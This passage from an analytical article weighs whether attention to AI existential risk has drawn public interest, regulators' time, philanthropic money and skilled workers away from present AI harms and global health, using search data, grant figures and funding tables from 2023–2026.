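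Behaviour outside the experiments fits that conclusion. Existential risk became major news in the spring of 2023, after an open letter calling for a pause and a statement on extinction signed by leading researchers and executives. Google searches for "AI ethics", algorithmic bias and AI copyright rose afterwards, though searches for autonomous weapons fell. In a simple statistical model that allowed for general interest in AI, more searches about existential risk went with fewer about copyright but more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most other topics showed no clear effect. This evidence is weak because ChatGPT had already made people more curious about AI in general, and a simple model can't fully separate that from the effect of the news about existential risk.

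Groups that work on present harms didn't lose their funders either, at least at first. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on the present harms of AI. Large grants can take many months to arrange, though, so decisions made in 2023 may be weak evidence about later years.

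### What did regulators have time for?

Swoboda and colleagues restate the critics' argument as a set of premises. It holds that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and ask to regulate themselves.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws for future systems.

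According to the argument, these effects of talking about existential risk distract people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are also prominent in policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually play down the risks.

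On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues point to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. In 2024 California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims behind the charge are largely unsupported. They concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

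That is a useful reply to the argument as Swoboda and colleagues state it, but the critics don't need all four effects. If politicians were neglecting present harms in favour of future ones, the critics' objection would stand whether or not investors were also overenthusiastic. Swoboda and colleagues also rely on the search and funding data from 2023, so their paper adds little independent evidence. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter calling for a pause.

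A larger problem is that a list of laws that passed doesn't show which laws would have passed otherwise. Three of the four sessions on risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that bias and misinformation mattered too, but that national governments and existing international talks were better placed to deal with them. That division of labour is reasonable if ministers gave those other talks equal attention, but nobody has shown whether they did.

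Some later government actions seem to support the critics. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't list discrimination or job losses among the dangers that companies should monitor. The European Union's powers over the most capable models also took effect before its main rules for high-risk uses. But there are other possible explanations, including lobbying by companies and the difficulty of writing rules for thousands of different uses. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, removing its provisions on both present harms and catastrophic risks. Opposition to regulation may hinder both kinds of rules more than competition between their supporters does.

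A better test would count committee hearings, consultations and regulators' staff hours by topic, before and after the spring of 2023. Few such counts seem to exist, so neither side has much reason to be confident in its claims about regulators' time.

### A smaller share of more money

Lucas Moore of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, surveyed more than 70 organisations that raise or direct money along effective altruist lines. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), he estimates that in 2025 about 50% of this money went to global health, 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks (which include pandemics as well as AI), 10% to animal welfare and 5% to climate change. The share for catastrophic risks was up from about 20% in 2024.

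A falling share doesn't have to mean less money. The total grew from about $1.2 billion to about $2 billion, so Moore's percentages imply these sums:

| Purpose | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | $240 million (20%) | $600 million (30%) |
| Everything else | $960 million (80%) | $1.4 billion (70%) |
| Total | $1.2 billion | $2 billion |

Other causes' share of funding fell by ten percentage points, but the amount they received rose by about $440 million. GiveWell, which supports only global health, directed about $490 million, twice as much as before. Cuts in government aid may have encouraged some of its donors to give, though Moore is unsure how much the cuts mattered.

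If donors had kept the old split, the other causes would have received $1.6 billion, or $200 million more than they did. Whether the focus on AI reduced their funding by that amount depends on whether the donors would have given the $200 million anyway. If someone gives more because she is worried about AI, the extra money doesn't come from what she would have given to fight malaria. People have argued about the same question in climate finance for years.

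The rise in the share for catastrophic risks came entirely from Coefficient Giving, which put roughly half of its 2025 money into them. Among all the other organisations, that share fell from about 20% to 10%, while the share for global health rose from about 60% to 70%. A small donor who worries that the whole movement has abandoned health is therefore mostly reacting to one funder's decisions. Coefficient Giving has also committed an average of $1.5 billion a year to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026–2028, more than the roughly $1 billion that all the organisations Moore covers sent to global health in 2025.

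Moore warns that the breakdown, which he made with help from the AI model Claude, is rough. The underlying spreadsheet isn't public, and a few funders, including one devoted to AI safety, didn't supply figures. The 2024 percentages look particularly doubtful. Subtracting the other organisations' share leaves only about $130 million for Coefficient Giving's work on catastrophic risks, but Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million that year to AI safety and security alone. Rounding, or the difference between promising money and paying it, could explain the gap. If the share for catastrophic risks in 2024 was higher than 20%, the shift towards them was smaller than it appears.

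An earlier, unofficial tally of grants since 2012 shows how easily such data can mislead. In 2025 it seemed to show that effective altruist funding was falling and that AI was taking money from global health. Its compiler had estimated GiveWell's total for the year by doubling the grants in its database for the first six months. Readers pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant much more than this, and that the tally left out several large funders. With better figures, overall funding no longer seemed to be falling, and GiveWell's was holding steady, though it wasn't growing as fast as the total. The compiler withdrew some of the original conclusions. Records of catastrophic-risk grants were also incomplete, and may have left out as much as half of Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending in that area.

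AI may have displaced work on other catastrophic risks more than work on global health. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025. By one outside estimate, based on the organisations' websites, about $29 million (86%) went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. Other global catastrophes, such as nuclear war, got about $160,000. The fund used to spread its money more widely, and several of its past grantees have switched to AI.

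All these sums are small next to government aid. American foreign aid fell from an average of about $75 billion a year in 2022–2024 to about $50 billion in 2025, according to the Center for Global Development's blog post *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*. That fall is about forty times the total Moore's organisations spent on catastrophic risks. If a clinic in Malawi has lost its funding, cuts to American aid are a far more likely cause than AI safety grants.

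### Will AI fortunes pay for other causes?

AI could also bring other causes a great deal of new money. The same post says that AI wealth could produce $37–100 billion a year in philanthropic spending over the next few years, a range taken from a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), CGD's introduction to the series, gives $50–100 billion, which is also not the think tank's own estimate.

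According to TNW, a technology news site, Ransohoff reached the lower figure by estimating the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion and assuming a payout of 10% a year. At that rate, a payout of $100 billion a year would require assets of $1 trillion.

In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, considers the 10% plausible because these donors may want to spend quickly, but he stresses that everything depends on the value of two volatile companies. In the same conversation, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, points out that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1–1.5% a year. He fears that much of the money will sit in donor-advised funds, which give donors immediate tax relief but set no deadline for passing the money to charities.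 Berger thinks this is a lesser problem because such funds seem to pay out around 20% a year on average.

*Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), by the donor advisory firm Geneva Global, takes the sceptical side. It quotes Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, who says the very rich typically give away about 1.2% of their assets a year. That rate may be too low for the OpenAI Foundation, whose assets are already set aside for charitable purposes. Berger expects it to become a private foundation, which would have to pay out 5% a year, and he says the foundation holds roughly half of the money.

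The table applies these rates to Ransohoff's $370 billion. Its last column assumes that a third of the money would go to global development. That assumption comes from a think tank, the Center for Global Development, which calls it optimistic.

| Yearly payout | Total per year | A third, for global development |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of everything | $37 billion | $12 billion |
| 5% from the OpenAI Foundation, 1.2% from everyone else | about $11 billion | about $4 billion |
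| 1.2% of everything | about $4 billion | about $1.5 billion |

The OECD reports that foundations and other private donors gave $12.6–13.7 billion a year for development in other countries in 2020–2023. The amount in the top row would almost double that, and the amount in the bottom row would add about a tenth. Even the bottom amount is more than Moore's organisations together sent to global health in 2025, so AI wealth could easily bring more money to present problems than the focus on AI has taken from them.

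This doesn't fully answer the critics, because the money comes from the AI boom and would exist even if nobody worried about extinction. That worry may still affect where the money goes. Moore notes that many of the newly rich already belonged to the effective giving movement, and that Dario Amodei pledged a tenth of his income when he was a student. But a health charity that depends on Anthropic shares has a reason to hope that AI companies stay valuable, and perhaps to keep quiet about the harm they do. Reich argues that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power that deserves scrutiny even when the causes are good. Hanna and Bender have a similar worry about who benefits from the AI story.

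### Where would they have worked otherwise?

The charge that AI draws skilled people away from present problems has the least evidence. The philosophical article *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Washington Post piece on how Stanford and other elite universities became "fixated on the AI apocalypse". Critics in the piece complained that students obsessed over one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others. Since then, 80,000 Hours has shifted its careers advice towards AI, and Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million over two years to Kairos, which brings people into AI safety.

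More money for AI safety may draw more people away from other causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, an unreviewed model on a personal forum, estimates that donors will want to spend about $6.8 billion on AI safety in 2028, but that the field could responsibly use only about $0.9 billion. Funders might save the surplus or give it to other causes. They might also spend it on recruiting, so a health charity that gained a donor could still lose its best economist. According to Ransohoff, the intermediaries that new donors trust, such as GiveWell, might have to grow five- or tenfold to handle the money, so they would be trying to hire some of the same people.

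Some moves to AI-linked organizations do not clearly take people away from global health. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient Giving, where he ran a portfolio of science and health grants, to lead similar work at the OpenAI Foundation. His new employer's money comes from AI, but he still works on health. Kanika Bahl left Evidence Action for the AI Access Initiative, which backs AI tools. Whether that move was a loss to global health depends on whether the tools work.

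Researchers can't measure diversion without knowing what people would have done otherwise. Suppose 1,000 people join AI safety organisations in a year. If 900 of them would have written software for banks and advertisers, global health has lost at most 100 people, and it may have lost almost none if most of the remaining 100 would have gone into government or universities. The 2019 survey of effective altruists implies that about a quarter of all members had switched from favouring global poverty to favouring another cause, but many of them may never have had a job in global poverty.

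Employers could find out more with little effort. AI safety organisations could ask each new recruit for their previous field and second-choice job, and global health charities could ask the same of staff who leave. If malaria charities kept losing experienced managers to AI, funders could pay those managers more or recruit from industries where losing staff would do little harm.
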